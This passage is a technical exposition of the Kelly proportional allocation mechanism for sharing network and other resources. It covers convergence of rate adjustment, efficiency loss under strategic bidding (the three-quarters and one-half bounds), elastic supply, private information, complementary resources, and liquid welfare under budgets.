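where λ_i is the sum of the marking fractions along its route and κ sets the speed of adjustment. The first term is a steady increase in proportion to the sender's payment, and the second is a decrease in proportion to the marks it receives. For instance, a sender who pays 2 and finds 10% of its packets marked settles at a rate of 20, where the two terms cancel. The marking fraction acts as the price, and the sender doesn't need to know how many others share its links.

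Kelly and his co-authors proved that these rates converge to a single stable point from any positive starting rates. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps rising until the system comes to rest. Here it is

U(x) = sum over i of b_i · log x_i − congestion costs at all links.

If sender i raises its rate slightly, U changes by b_i/x_i − λ_i per unit of increase. The algorithm moves x_i by κ · x_i times this quantity, so each sender always moves in the direction that increases U. Since U has only one maximum, the rates must converge to it. A second theorem allows agents to revise their payments while the rates adjust. If each agent continuously sets b_i = x_i · v_i'(x_i), as a price taker would, the rates converge to the point that maximises the sum of the valuations minus the congestion costs. These costs replace the fixed capacities of the original problem, so the result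 matches the earlier one closely only if the costs rise steeply as a link fills up.

In a second type of algorithm, each link gradually raises its price when demand exceeds its target load and lowers it otherwise, while senders immediately set their rates to b_i/λ_i. Kelly and his co-authors proved that this version converges to the same point.

These proofs assume that signals arrive instantly. In a real network they take time, and senders who react strongly to old information can overshoot. *Congestion pricing and non-cooperative games in communication networks* (Ganesh, Laevens and Steinberg, 2006) studies price takers who must choose their rates before they know the price. In a simple case of the model, the price equals the total load and the agents together always plan to spend 1, so the equilibrium price is 1. Suppose the agents expect each price to equal the last one. After a price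 of 2, they send 1/2, which makes the price 1/2. They then send 2, which returns the price to 2, and the price alternates between these two values forever.

Averaging solves the problem. If the agents set each new forecast halfway between their last forecast and the actual price, their forecasts go from 2 to 1.25, then 1.025, then about 1.0003. Ganesh and colleagues prove that the price converges from any starting point if agents put little enough weight on the latest price. But if agents put too little weight on it, they respond slowly when conditions change.

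TCP, the protocol that controls most Internet traffic in these models, also speeds up gradually and slows down when it detects congestion, but its rates are not proportionally fair. It halves its sending window after a lost packet, which corresponds roughly to α = 2 in Mo and Walrand's family. Its rate is also inversely proportional to the round-trip time of a packet and its acknowledgement, so distant connections get less. Kelly shows that users may therefore get faster downloads from a nearby server behind two congested links than from a distant server behind one.

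Kelly's framework has still influenced the design of Internet protocols. *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of research impact, cites Multipath TCP, which sends data over several routes at once. Apple included Multipath TCP in iOS 7 in 2013.

### When is price taking reasonable?

A price taker expects an extra dollar to buy 1/p of the resource. But the extra dollar also raises the price, so it really buys only

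(1 − x_i)/p.

The difference is only 1% for an agent with 1% of the resource, but 50% for an agent with half of it.

The example with straight-line valuations is a particularly bad case for the assumption that agents can't move the price. Agent 1 bids 1 for the whole unit, while agent 2 bids nothing. Agent 1 bids that much only because it believes its bid can't change the price of 1. If it cut its bid to 0.01, it would still get the whole unit, and its payoff would rise from 0 to 0.99. But agent 2 would then have a reason to start bidding, and the outcome would depend on how the two respond to each other.

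Price taking is more plausible in large groups. Johari proves that the welfare lost to strategic bidding approaches zero as every agent's share becomes negligible. A large number of agents does not guarantee negligible shares, because one of a thousand users may still take half the link.

Lack of information can also make agents behave as price takers. Ganesh and colleagues point out that network users typically don't know how many others share a link or what the others' valuations are. They see only past prices and their own past rates. But an agent large enough to move the price could discover this by changing its bid and watching how the price responds, and Johari notes that software could do this for a user.

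Whether price taking is plausible therefore depends on who is bidding. Millions of people downloading files have no reason to think about their effect on the price. But if network operators sell capacity only in bulk, the bidders may be a handful of service providers. Johari raises the same concern about electricity markets, where only a few firms typically compete at any one point on the grid. Price taking is even less plausible when two departments share a computer, since at least one of them must hold half the machine or more.

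## What is lost when agents know that their bids move the price?

When agents take the price as given, the allocation is efficient, because each agent buys until an extra unit is worth exactly its price. An agent who knows that a higher bid makes its whole share more expensive stops buying sooner, so part of the resource goes to agents who value it less. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that the resulting loss is at most a quarter of the highest possible welfare when valuations are concave and supply is fixed.

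### Where a price anticipator stops

Let B be the total of the other agents' bids. Agent i chooses b_i to maximise

v_i(b_i / (b_i + B)) − b_i.

One more dollar raises its share by B/(b_i + B)². Since p = b_i + B, and the others hold B/p = 1 − x_i of the resource, this is the same (1 − x_i)/p as before. The extra share is worth v_i'(x_i) · (1 − x_i)/p to the agent, which keeps raising its bid until this value falls to one dollar. Its best bid therefore satisfies

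v_i'(x_i) · (1 − x_i) = p if it bids something, and v_i'(0) ≤ p if it bids nothing.

A price taker's condition does not include the factor 1 − x_i. With this factor, an agent that holds half the resource stops raising its bid when another slice is worth twice its price to the agent, and one that holds 90% stops when it is worth ten times its price.

All agents pay the same price p per unit, but an agent i with share x_i values a small extra amount at p/(1 − x_i) per unit, which is higher for agents with larger shares. Moving a small amount from an agent with a small share to one with a large share would therefore raise welfare. The agent with the large share doesn't bid for that amount because the higher price would also apply to everything it already holds.

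Johari shows that every agent who receives something in the best division also receives something at equilibrium. The reverse is not true, because when large agents hold back, the price falls and agents who should get nothing find it worthwhile to bid.

### The example with two agents

Take again one unit and two agents who value a share x at x and x/2. Their conditions are

1 − x_1 = p and (1 − x_2)/2 = p.

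Since the shares add up to 1, the first condition gives x_2 = p and the second gives x_1 = 2p. The price is therefore 1/3, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the bids are 2/9 and 1/9. Welfare is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, compared with 1 when both agents are price takers.

Agent 1 could increase its share from 2/3 to 3/4 by raising its bid from 2/9 to 1/3, but it would pay an extra 0.111 for an additional share worth 0.083 to it.

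Both agents are better off than they were as price takers, when each had a payoff of zero. Agent 1's payoff is now 4/9 and agent 2's is 1/18. The manager is worse off because its revenue falls from 1 to 1/3.

For two linear valuations with slopes 1 and s, where s is less than 1, the same calculation gives shares of 1/(1 + s) and s/(1 + s), and welfare is

(1 + s²)/(1 + s).

This is close to 1 when s is near 1, because it then hardly matters who gets the resource, and when s is near 0, because agent 2 then gets very little. Johari finds the lowest value at s = 0.41, where welfare is about 83% of the best possible. The example, with s = 0.5, is therefore close to the worst case for two agents with linear valuations.

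### Who gains from the lower price?

Johari proves that the equilibrium price is always lower with price anticipators than with price takers. With slopes 1 and s, the price falls from 1 to s/(1 + s). This is close to zero when agent 2 cares little about the resource, because agent 1 then faces hardly any competition.

When all valuations are linear, the price is at least half of the second-highest slope. That slope is what the manager would earn from a Vickrey auction of the whole unit, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the example, a Vickrey auction would bring in 1/2, while the Kelly mechanism brings in 1/3.

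The agents do not always gain what the manager loses. Suppose agent 1 values a share x at 2x − x², and a very large number of tiny agents each value a share x at x. The tiny agents keep the price at about 1 whether agent 1 is a price taker or a price anticipator. Agent 1 buys half the resource as a price taker, for a payoff of 0.25, but only 29% as a price anticipator, for a payoff of 0.21. It bids less as a price anticipator because it takes the others' bids as given, but at equilibrium the tiny agents buy the rest of the resource, so their bids are higher than they would be if agent 1 were a price taker.

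The manager might try to recover revenue by offering less than it has. Johari shows that this doesn't work if all valuations are linear, because revenue is then proportional to the capacity on offer. It can work with curved valuations. If two agents each value x units at 2x − x², up to one unit, a manager with 1.9 units earns 0.095 by offering all 1.9 and 0.5 by offering only one. The guarantee of three quarters covers only losses from the agents' behaviour, so a manager who withholds capacity can cause further losses.

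### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The equilibrium condition looks like a price taker's condition for an agent whose valuation has slope v_i'(x)(1 − x) instead of v_i'(x). One can build such a valuation for each agent by adding up these slopes:

w_i(x) = the integral from 0 to x of v_i'(z)(1 − z) dz.

The slope of w_i falls as x rises, because v_i' doesn't rise and 1 − x falls. The sum of all the w_i is therefore strictly concave, and exactly one division of the resource maximises it. At that division, the slope of w_i is the same for every agent who receives a share, and no higher for any other agent. These are the equilibrium conditions, with the common slope as the price p, so agent i bids p · x_i.

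The argument works only if at least two agents bid positive amounts, since a lone bidder can always gain by bidding less. The division that maximises the sum of the w_i never gives everything to one agent, because an agent with the whole resource has an adjusted slope of zero, and moving a small slice to anyone else would raise the sum. So there is exactly one equilibrium whenever there are at least two agents and their valuations are concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable (without kinks).

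Price anticipators end up with the division that would be best if the adjusted valuations w_i were their true valuations. In the example, w_1(x) = x − x²/2 and w_2(x) = x/2 − x²/4, and their sum is highest when agent 1 gets 2/3 of the resource. The whole unit counts for only 1/2 in w_1, although agent 1 values it at 1, while a small slice counts for almost its full value.

Hajek and Gopalakrishnan proved this result in 2002 while studying small Internet providers that bid for capacity from larger ones. Gibbens and Kelly had already dealt with linear valuations in 1999. La and Anantharam gave the first result for general valuations in 2000, but required every bid to lie between a positive minimum and a fixed maximum. Maheswaran and Basar removed the problem of zero bids in 2003 by adding a small constant to the sum of the bids, so that a lone bidder no longer gets everything for a tiny payment.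 Caragiannis and colleagues have since used a similar concave function for a wider family of rules, some of which waste less than the Kelly mechanism.

The sum of the w_i helps to find the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that agents will reach it. In some games, called potential games, a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its action, so players who keep improving their own payoffs move towards its maximum. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that the sum of the w_i is not such a function.

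### Why at least three quarters survives

A weaker guarantee of one half follows almost at once. Integration by parts gives

w_i(x) = (1 − x) · v_i(x) + x · (the average of v_i between 0 and x).

The average of a concave valuation between 0 and x is at least half of v_i(x), and it is at most v_i(x). So w_i(x) lies between half of v_i(x) and all of it. Now compare the equilibrium with the best division:

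half of the best welfare ≤ sum of w_i at the best division ≤ sum of w_i at equilibrium ≤ welfare at equilibrium.

The middle step holds because the equilibrium maximises the sum of the w_i.

To raise the guarantee to three quarters, Johari and Tsitsiklis first show that linear valuations are the worst case. They take any equilibrium and replace each agent's valuation with its tangent line at the agent's share. The equilibrium depends only on the slopes at those shares, so it stays the same, and its welfare does too. But a concave function lies below its tangent, so the best possible welfare can only go up, and the ratio of equilibrium welfare to best possible welfare goes down or stays the same.

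These tangent lines may start above zero. Shifting them down to pass through the origin subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium welfare and the best welfare, so if the ratio of the two is below 1, it falls further. The resulting linear valuations have the same equilibrium and a ratio no better than the original.

The second part finds the worst set of linear valuations. Let agent 1 have the steepest slope, and choose units so that this slope is 1. The best division gives agent 1 everything, for a welfare of 1. At equilibrium the price is 1 − x_1, and any other agent i who holds something must have the slope

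a_i = (1 − x_1)/(1 − x_i).

This is at least 1 − x_1. The other agents hold 1 − x_1 of the resource between them, so they get a value of at least (1 − x_1)² from it. Therefore

welfare ≥ x_1 + (1 − x_1)² = 3/4 + (x_1 − 1/2)².

The right-hand side is never below 3/4, and it equals 3/4 when agent 1 has exactly half the resource. (Johari and Tsitsiklis reach the same expression by first fixing x_1, showing that an equal split among the others is worst, and then letting their number grow.)

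Welfare comes close to this limit when all the other agents are small, because each a_i is then close to 1 − x_1. The worst case is therefore one agent with slope 1 and many small agents with slope 1/2. The table shows the running example as more agents like agent 2 join.

| Number of agents with slope 1/2 | Share of agent 1 | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
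| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.751 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

A small agent has almost no effect on the price, so it has no reason to hold back. A crowd of small agents bids the price up to nearly 1/2, their value for each unit of the resource. Agent 1 stops at half the resource, because at that point it gains from an extra slice only if the slice is worth more than twice the price, and the slice is worth exactly twice the price. The other half goes to agents who value it half as much as agent 1 does, which accounts for the lost quarter of the maximum total value.

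In this example, the loss grows as more agents join, because agent 1 keeps half of the resource however many others there are. Adding bidders therefore does not necessarily reduce the loss.

The proof also yields a bound that a manager can use without knowing any valuations. Since an agent's slope at equilibrium is p/(1 − x_i), the agent with the largest share also has the steepest slope. If its share is x, the loss is at most x(1 − x) of the best possible welfare. If the largest share is 10%, the loss is at most 9%. It is also at most 9% if the largest share is 90%, because little of the resource is then left to misallocate. The manager can calculate the largest share from the bids, but the bound holds only if the bids are in equilibrium.

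The ratio 4/3 also appears in traffic routing. Roughgarden and Tardos found that when drivers choose their own routes and delays rise linearly with traffic, total travel time is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Their bound does not hold for other delay functions, whereas the Kelly mechanism's bound holds for all concave valuations. Johari and Tsitsiklis left open whether the two results are related.

### How much is lost with curved valuations?

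Linear valuations are an extreme case, since they mean that an agent's hundredth slice is worth as much to it as the first. Suppose instead that agent 1 values a share x at 2√x and agent 2 values it at √x. The best division equalises their slopes, 1/√x_1 and 1/(2√x_2), and gives agent 1 a share of 0.8. At equilibrium

(1 − x_1)/√x_1 = (1 − x_2)/(2√x_2).

Substituting x_2 = 1 − x_1 and rearranging gives x_1/x_2 = 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so agent 1 gets about 0.61 of the resource and agent 2 gets about 0.39. Almost a fifth of the resource goes to the wrong agent, but welfare is 2.19, about 98% of the maximum of 2.24.

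The next table compares this case with two earlier ones. In each, agent 2 values any share half as much as agent 1 would.

| Valuation of agent 1 | Best share for agent 1 | Share at equilibrium | Price with price takers | Price at equilibrium | Welfare as a fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 2x − x² | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 99% |
| 2√x | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 98% |

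Curvature reduces the loss because the two agents' valuations have equal slopes at the best division. Moving a first small slice from agent 1 to agent 2 therefore loses almost no value, since agent 2 values it almost as much as agent 1 does. The loss per slice grows as the division moves further from the best one. With linear valuations, by contrast, every slice that goes to agent 2 loses half of its value.

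The price falls by about half in the second and third cases even though hardly any welfare is lost, so curvature doesn't protect revenue the way it protects welfare. A manager who needs the bids to pay for the resource may therefore have more reason to worry about strategic bidding than one who only wants the resource used well.

Three pairs of valuations are too few to establish what is typical, but they show that 3/4 is a poor forecast of the welfare in any particular case. Welfare gets close to that bound only when one agent holds about half the resource, many small agents hold the rest, and all their valuations are nearly linear. If a model assumes linear valuations only for simplicity, the bound probably overstates the loss.

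### Bidding on several links

An agent on a network often needs capacity on several links at once. Johari and Tsitsiklis let agents submit a separate bid for each link, and each link divides its capacity in proportion to the bids it receives. An agent whose only route crosses two links can send at most the smaller of its two allocations. If an agent has several routes, it spreads its traffic across them to send as much as possible.

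This game may have no equilibrium, even with many agents. Suppose everyone's traffic crosses a link with capacity 1 and then a link with capacity 2. The second link can never be full. If agents pay for it, at least one of them has more capacity there than it can use, and it gains by cutting its bid. If nobody pays for it, nobody gets any capacity there, and an agent with capacity on the first link could get all it needs on the second with a tiny bid.

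Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting agents both bid for capacity and request it. Requests count only at a link that receives no money, and the link grants them if they fit within its capacity. With this change, an equilibrium always exists. In the example, agents compete for the first link as usual and use the second for free because it isn't scarce. The proof adds a small imaginary bid at every link, as Maheswaran and Basar did for a single resource, and then shrinks it to zero. Whether the equilibrium is unique remained open for general networks.

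The guarantee is still three quarters. The proof divides the value of extra traffic to each agent among the links the agent pays for, so that each of these links becomes a separate game with linear valuations. In the earlier network, agent 1 uses both links and agents 2 and 3 use one link each. Suppose agent 1 values each unit of its rate at 2, and the others value theirs at 1/2.

Agent 1's value of 2 splits into 1 for each link, so each link works like the two-agent example. Agent 1 bids 2/9 on each link and gets 2/3 of it. The other two agents each bid 1/9 on their own link and get 1/3 of it. Welfare is 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, compared with 2 if agent 1 gets everything, so the ratio is again 5/6.

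Since each link loses at most a quarter, the whole network also loses at most a quarter, however complicated it is. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the result beyond networks to any set of resources, as long as each agent's valuation is a concave function of the amounts it receives. For instance, the agents could be factories that bid for several raw materials.

The result does not directly cover Kelly's original scheme, in which each agent names one total payment and the network splits it among the links. Johari shows that if agents are in equilibrium with separate bids, Kelly's scheme would give every paying agent the same rate for the same total payment. But when an agent changes its total payment in Kelly's scheme, the network may also split the other agents' payments differently, whereas separate bids stay where the agents put them. An agent's best payment in one scheme may therefore not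 be its best in the other.

### When the manager can supply more

So far the supply has been fixed, but a network link can often carry more traffic if its users accept longer delays, and a power station can generate more electricity by burning more fuel. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) studies a manager who can supply any total amount f at a cost. The price p(f) is the cost of the last unit supplied, and it rises with f. The manager chooses f so that the bids add up to f · p(f), and each agent receives b_i/p(f) units. Success is now measured by the surplus, which is the sum of the valuations minus the cost of supply.

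Price takers still reach the highest possible surplus. A price anticipator who buys x_i units stops where

v_i'(x_i) · (1 − β · x_i/f) = p(f).

Here β = e/(1 + e), where e is the percentage by which the price rises when supply grows by 1%. With a fixed supply, β would be 1, but it is lower when supply can grow because part of an extra dollar pays for more supply instead of raising the price. An agent with a given fraction of the total therefore holds back less than it would with a fixed supply.

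Even so, the guarantee is weaker. Johari and colleagues prove that the surplus at equilibrium is at least 4√2 − 5 (about 66%) of the maximum, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

Agents can also buy too little in total, a loss that cannot occur when supply is fixed. Suppose the two agents with valuations x and x/2 face a price of p(f) = f, so that supplying f units costs f²/2. Surplus is highest when agent 1 gets one unit and agent 2 gets nothing, which yields 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. At equilibrium, agent 1 buys only half a unit at a price of 1/2, and agent 2 buys nothing because the price equals its value per unit. The surplus is then 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, or three quarters of the maximum. The entire loss comes from agent 1 buying too little, since everything sold still goes to the agent who values it most.

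In the worst case, however, the total supply is almost exactly the efficient amount. The price rises steadily to 0.586 as supply grows to one unit, then rises so steeply that any more is prohibitively expensive. Agent 1 has a slope of 1, and many small agents have slopes of about 0.586. At equilibrium the agents buy one unit in total, and agent 1 gets 0.414 of it.

| | Equilibrium | Best division |
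|---|---|---|
| Total value to agents | 0.757 | 1 |
| Cost of supply | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Surplus | 0.464 | 0.707 |

The agents' total value falls by 24%, slightly less than in the worst case with a fixed supply. But the cost of supply does not depend on which agents receive the resource. Subtracting it from both columns leaves the absolute loss at 0.243 but reduces the total that the loss is divided by, so the loss becomes 34%. The elastic case is therefore worse mainly because the loss is measured against value net of costs, not because the agents misallocate more of the resource.

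The proof follows the one for fixed supply. Johari and colleagues replace the valuations with straight lines, scale the units so that the agents buy one unit in total, and find the worst set of slopes for a given price curve. They then show that the worst price curve has two straight pieces that meet at the amount the agents buy, and let the second piece become vertical.

Elastic supply also removes the difficulty with zero bids. A lone bidder can't get a large amount for a tiny payment, because the manager supplies only as much as the payment covers. An equilibrium therefore always exists, even with one agent or on a network where agents bid separately for each link. The 66% guarantee applies in these cases too. The equilibrium on a single link is unique if the price curve is smooth and e never falls as supply grows.

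The loss can be near 34% only if the cost curve bends sharply at exactly the amount the agents buy. Smoother curves have a lower maximum loss. If the price is proportional to f, the loss is at most 7/27, or about 26%. If the price is proportional to a higher power of f, the maximum loss is smaller still, and it approaches 25% as the power grows and the curve increasingly resembles a fixed capacity.

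## Does the guarantee survive private information, several resources and budgets?

The guarantee of three quarters assumes that agents know enough about one another to settle on definite bids, that their valuations are concave, and that they can afford any bid. Real agents often bid without knowing who else is interested, or run out of money. In most cases studied, the Kelly mechanism still achieves about half of the best possible result. But when agents have private information and need several resources together, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

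### Bidding without knowing the competition

Two agents again share one unit. Agent 1 values a share x at x. Agent 2 values it at x/2 on half the days and at nothing on the others, and agent 1 has to bid without knowing which kind of day it is. In equilibrium, agent 1 always bids 1/8, and agent 2 bids 1/8 on the days when it is interested. Each gets half the unit on those days, whereas agent 1 would get two thirds if it knew that agent 2 was interested. Agent 1 bids cautiously because it pays the same on days without competition, when any positive bid would win everything. Average welfare is 0.875, compared with 0.917 if agent 1 knew what kind of day it was.

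In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each agent knows its own valuation and the probabilities of the others' valuations, and it cannot raise its expected payoff by bidding differently, whatever its valuation. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over everyone's bids, possibly correlated, from which no agent gains on average by switching to a fixed bid. This second concept matters for bidding software. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) note in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* that the overall pattern of bids approaches such an equilibrium if every agent uses a learning method that does at least as well in the long run as the best fixed bid.

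Johari and Tsitsiklis proved the 3/4 bound by replacing each valuation with its tangent line at the agent's share. Caragiannis and Voudouris point out in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* that this step fails when shares are random. Agent 1 gets half the unit on some days and all of it on others. If its valuation were curved, a tangent at one half would leave its bid unchanged but overstate the value it gets on days when it receives the whole unit. Equilibrium welfare would then rise along with the best possible welfare, so the linear case might no longer be the worst.

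Shares vary randomly because valuations are private or because bids are correlated. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that, with one resource and concave valuations, an agent never has two different best bids, so it has no reason to randomise its bid.

### An alternative bid for every agent

Most proofs for these settings pick one alternative bid for each agent and use the fact that, at equilibrium, the agent does at least as well as it would with that bid. They therefore don't need to describe the equilibrium. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang (2015), in *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*, found an alternative bid that gives a short proof of a guarantee of one half.

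Let o_i be agent i's share in the best division, and let B be the total of the others' bids, which may be random. The agent draws a number B′ from the same distribution as B and bids o_i · B′. Since o_i is at most 1, its share is

o_i · B′ / (o_i · B′ + B) ≥ o_i · B′ / (B′ + B).

B and B′ come independently from the same distribution, so any two values are equally likely in either order. The agent gets at least o_i · B′/(B′ + B) in one order and at least o_i · B/(B′ + B) in the other, and these two lower bounds add up to o_i.

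Now suppose that the agent's valuation is subadditive, meaning that v(x + y) ≤ v(x) + v(y) for any x and y. The values in the two orders then add up to at least v_i(o_i), so their average is at least half of that. The agent's expected payment is o_i times the expected value of B. Therefore

expected payoff of agent i ≥ v_i(o_i)/2 − o_i · E[B].

Adding this up over all agents gives half of the best welfare minus a weighted average of the others' bids. The weights o_i add up to 1, and no agent faces more than the total of all bids, so

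sum of payoffs ≥ (best welfare)/2 − expected total of all bids.

Welfare is the sum of the payoffs and the bids, since agents pay what they bid. Adding the bids to both sides gives welfare ≥ (best welfare)/2.

In the example with valuations x and x/2 and full information, agent 1 should get everything, so its alternative is to match agent 2's bid of 1/9. That would give it half the unit and a payoff of 7/18, slightly less than its equilibrium payoff of 8/18.

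When valuations are private, agent i does not know o_i, its share in the best division, because that division depends on the others' valuations. In the proof by Christodoulou and colleagues, the agent draws imaginary valuations for the others from the known probabilities and uses its share in the best division for those valuations. This works if valuations are independent, because the others' bids then follow the same distribution whatever agent i's valuation is. If valuations are correlated (say, because a cold day raises everybody's demand for electricity), the argument fails. Caragiannis and Voudouris could not extend their similar proof to that case, but found no example with a severe loss.

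The proof works for any number of resources. The agent bids separately on each resource, after drawing the other agents' totals for all the resources in a single draw, and the same two orders apply to each resource. With one resource, every concave valuation that starts at zero is subadditive, so the guarantee covers all the valuations in the earlier sections and some others with sudden jumps.

### How the bound reached one half

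Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos gave the first guarantee of this kind in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012): 2 − √3, or about 26.8%, of the best welfare, a loss factor of 3.73. Their alternative bid is also random, but its distribution depends only on the agent's own valuation and the best division, not on the others' bids. The result is weaker, but it is part of a general framework, called smoothness, that also covers agents who take part in several such mechanisms at once or one after another. With several resources, their bound requires that an extra slice of any resource be worth less the more an agent already has of that or any other resource. Such valuations are called lattice-submodular, and Christodoulou and colleagues show that all of them are subadditive.

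Caragiannis and Voudouris then raised the guarantee to one half for a single resource and concave valuations. Their proof compares each agent's bidding with a fixed alternative bid, equal to the agent's best share times the average total of the others' bids. Christodoulou and colleagues replaced the average with a random draw, which let them drop the assumption of concavity and extend the result to several resources.

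José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses established the link with traffic routing that Johari and Tsitsiklis had left open. Christodoulou and colleagues note that this result did not require concave valuations.

### Is one half the true figure?

For subadditive valuations, equilibrium welfare can be arbitrarily close to half the optimum, even with one resource and full information. Suppose agent 1 values any share x short of the whole at 1 + εx and the whole resource at 2, where ε is a small positive number, while agent 2 values a share x at εx. At equilibrium, both bid ε/4 and get half each. Welfare is 1 + ε, although giving everything to agent 1 would achieve 2. Agent 1 would need the whole resource to reach a value of 2, and no bid can win all of it while agent 2 bids a positive amount.

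Christodoulou and colleagues show that no scale-free rule can do better if each agent's payment depends only on its own bids. A rule is scale-free if multiplying every bid by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Their example for the Kelly mechanism has 100 resources. Agent 1 values any positive amount at 0.1, or at 0.2 if it has at least half of some resource. Agent 2 values any positive amount at 1, or at 2 if it has at least half of every resource. Both could be fully satisfied, for a welfare of 2.2.

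At equilibrium, agent 1 picks one resource at random and bids up to 0.01 on it. Agent 2 doesn't know which resource that is, and bidding on all 100 costs a hundred times as much as bidding on one. So 90% of the time agent 2 bids nothing, and a tie-breaking rule gives it the 99 resources that nobody bid on. Expected welfare is about 1.25, or 57% of the maximum, and this percentage falls towards 50% as the number of resources grows.

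A further lower bound covers all "simple" rules, roughly those where the number of different bids an agent can submit is not astronomically large. It relies on the result that agents with subadditive valuations may have to exchange a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of resources to guarantee more than half of the best welfare. This bound is weaker in one respect, because it applies to approximate equilibria, in which an agent could still gain slightly by changing its bid.

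All these lower bounds use valuations with jumps. With one resource and concave valuations, the true guarantee is between one half and three quarters for both Bayesian and coarse correlated equilibria. With full information, Caragiannis and Voudouris found no coarse correlated equilibria other than ordinary Nash equilibria, and they asked whether any others exist. They found that welfare can drop to 71.5% of the maximum if valuations are private and bids are correlated.

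They also showed that the method of alternative bids, in its usual form, cannot settle the question. In the worst case for the 3/4 bound, one agent has slope 1 and a crowd of agents have slopes close to 1/2. The first agent bids 1/4 and the others bid 1/4 in total, so the payoffs add up to only slightly more than 1/4. Any inequality of the type used above must also hold in this game, so it cannot prove a bound above 1/2, even though welfare in the game is 3/4. A better bound will therefore need an argument that uses more information about the equilibrium.

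### When an agent needs all the resources together

With several resources, a concave valuation need not be subadditive. Suppose an agent needs equal amounts of processor time and memory, and its valuation is the smaller of its two shares. This function is concave, but the agent values all the processor time alone at 0, all the memory alone at 0, and the two together at 1.

Christodoulou and colleagues prove that private information can make proportional allocation arbitrarily inefficient. When self-interested agents have concave valuations over m resources, welfare in a Bayesian equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by a factor of at least √m/2.

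Their example has two agents. Agent 1 values its allocation at the smallest of its shares of the m resources. Agent 2 wants only one resource, chosen at random, and values a share x of it at x/√m. Agent 1 doesn't know which resource agent 2 wants. The best division gives everything to agent 1, for a welfare of 1.

With 100 resources, agent 1 bids about 0.0008 on each at equilibrium, and agent 2 bids about 0.008 on the one it wants. Agent 1 gets all of the other 99 resources but only 1/11 of the contested one, which limits its value to 1/11. Agent 2 gets the remaining 10/11 of the contested resource. It values the whole resource at 1/10, so its share is also worth 1/11. Welfare is therefore 2/11, or 18% of the maximum.

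Agent 1 bids so little because it would have to raise its bid on all 100 resources to gain on only one. It already pays 0.083 for a value of 0.091. If it knew which resource agent 2 wanted, it could bid mostly on that one and next to nothing on the others. The game would then resemble the one with two linear valuations, here with slopes 1 and 0.1, and welfare would be about 92% of the maximum.

Agent 2 in the scale-free example also had to defend 100 resources against an attack on one. It lost only half its value because the 99 resources it kept were worth something without the hundredth. The size of the loss thus depends on whether resources are still useful when one is missing. In a network, capacity on one link is often useless without capacity on the others, because data that has to cross five links is stuck if one is full. The three-quarters guarantee for networks, in which agents bid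 separately on each link, may therefore be of little use when agents do not know who will compete for which link.

### Several constraints and full information

Complementary resources do much less harm when agents know what they are competing against. Christodoulou and colleagues also study a setting in which each agent i wants a single quantity x_i, such as a data rate or a production level, and each unit of it uses up a_ij of resource j. All the resource limits together define a polyhedron of feasible quantities, so researchers call this the polyhedral environment. The network with several links is one case. Agents bid on each resource, and the scarcest one determines how much each agent gets:

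x_i = the smallest, over the resources j that agent i uses, of (agent i's fraction of the bids on j) / a_ij.

Thanh Nguyen and Éva Tardos showed that, in this setting, equilibria in which agents do not randomize their bids achieve at least three quarters of the best welfare if valuations are concave. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the guarantee for subadditive valuations is exactly half of the best welfare.

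In their proof, if the best division gives agent i a fraction f of a resource, the agent's alternative bid is f times the others' total bid for that resource. The agent then gets f/(1 + f) of the resource, which is at least f/2. This holds for every resource it uses, so it can make at least half the quantity it would make under the best division, which is worth at least half as much by subadditivity. The rest of the proof is as before.

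This argument fails when the others' bids are random. On each resource, the agent's shares under the two orders of B and B′ still add up to at least its best share. But the agent's smallest share limits how much it can use, and the resource with the smallest share may differ between the two orders.

### What to measure when agents have budgets

Suppose agent i cannot pay more than its budget c_i and keeps any money it doesn't spend. (Tokens with no outside use lead to a different game.) In the example with valuations x and x/2, if agent 1 has a budget of 0.02, it bids all of it, agent 2 bids 0.08 in response, and agent 1 gets a fifth of the unit. If agent 1 valued the whole unit at 1,000 instead of 1, it would still bid 0.02 and get a fifth. Welfare would then be 200.4 out of a possible 1,000, and a smaller budget would reduce it further.

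No social welfare guarantee is therefore possible, because the best division depends on how much agent 1 values the unit, and agent 1's bid doesn't vary with that value. This isn't a fault of the mechanism, since no agent submitted the information it would need.

Researchers use liquid welfare instead, which counts each agent's value only up to its budget:

LW = min(v_1(x_1), c_1) + … + min(v_n(x_n), c_n).

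Shahar Dobzinski and Renato Paes Leme introduced this measure, and Syrgkanis and Tardos independently proposed it under the name "effective welfare". According to *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions* (2018), maximum liquid welfare is the most a seller could earn if they knew every valuation and budget. In the example, liquid welfare at equilibrium is 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42, which is about 82% of the maximum if agent 1 values the unit at 1 and still about 81% if agent 1 values it at 1,000.

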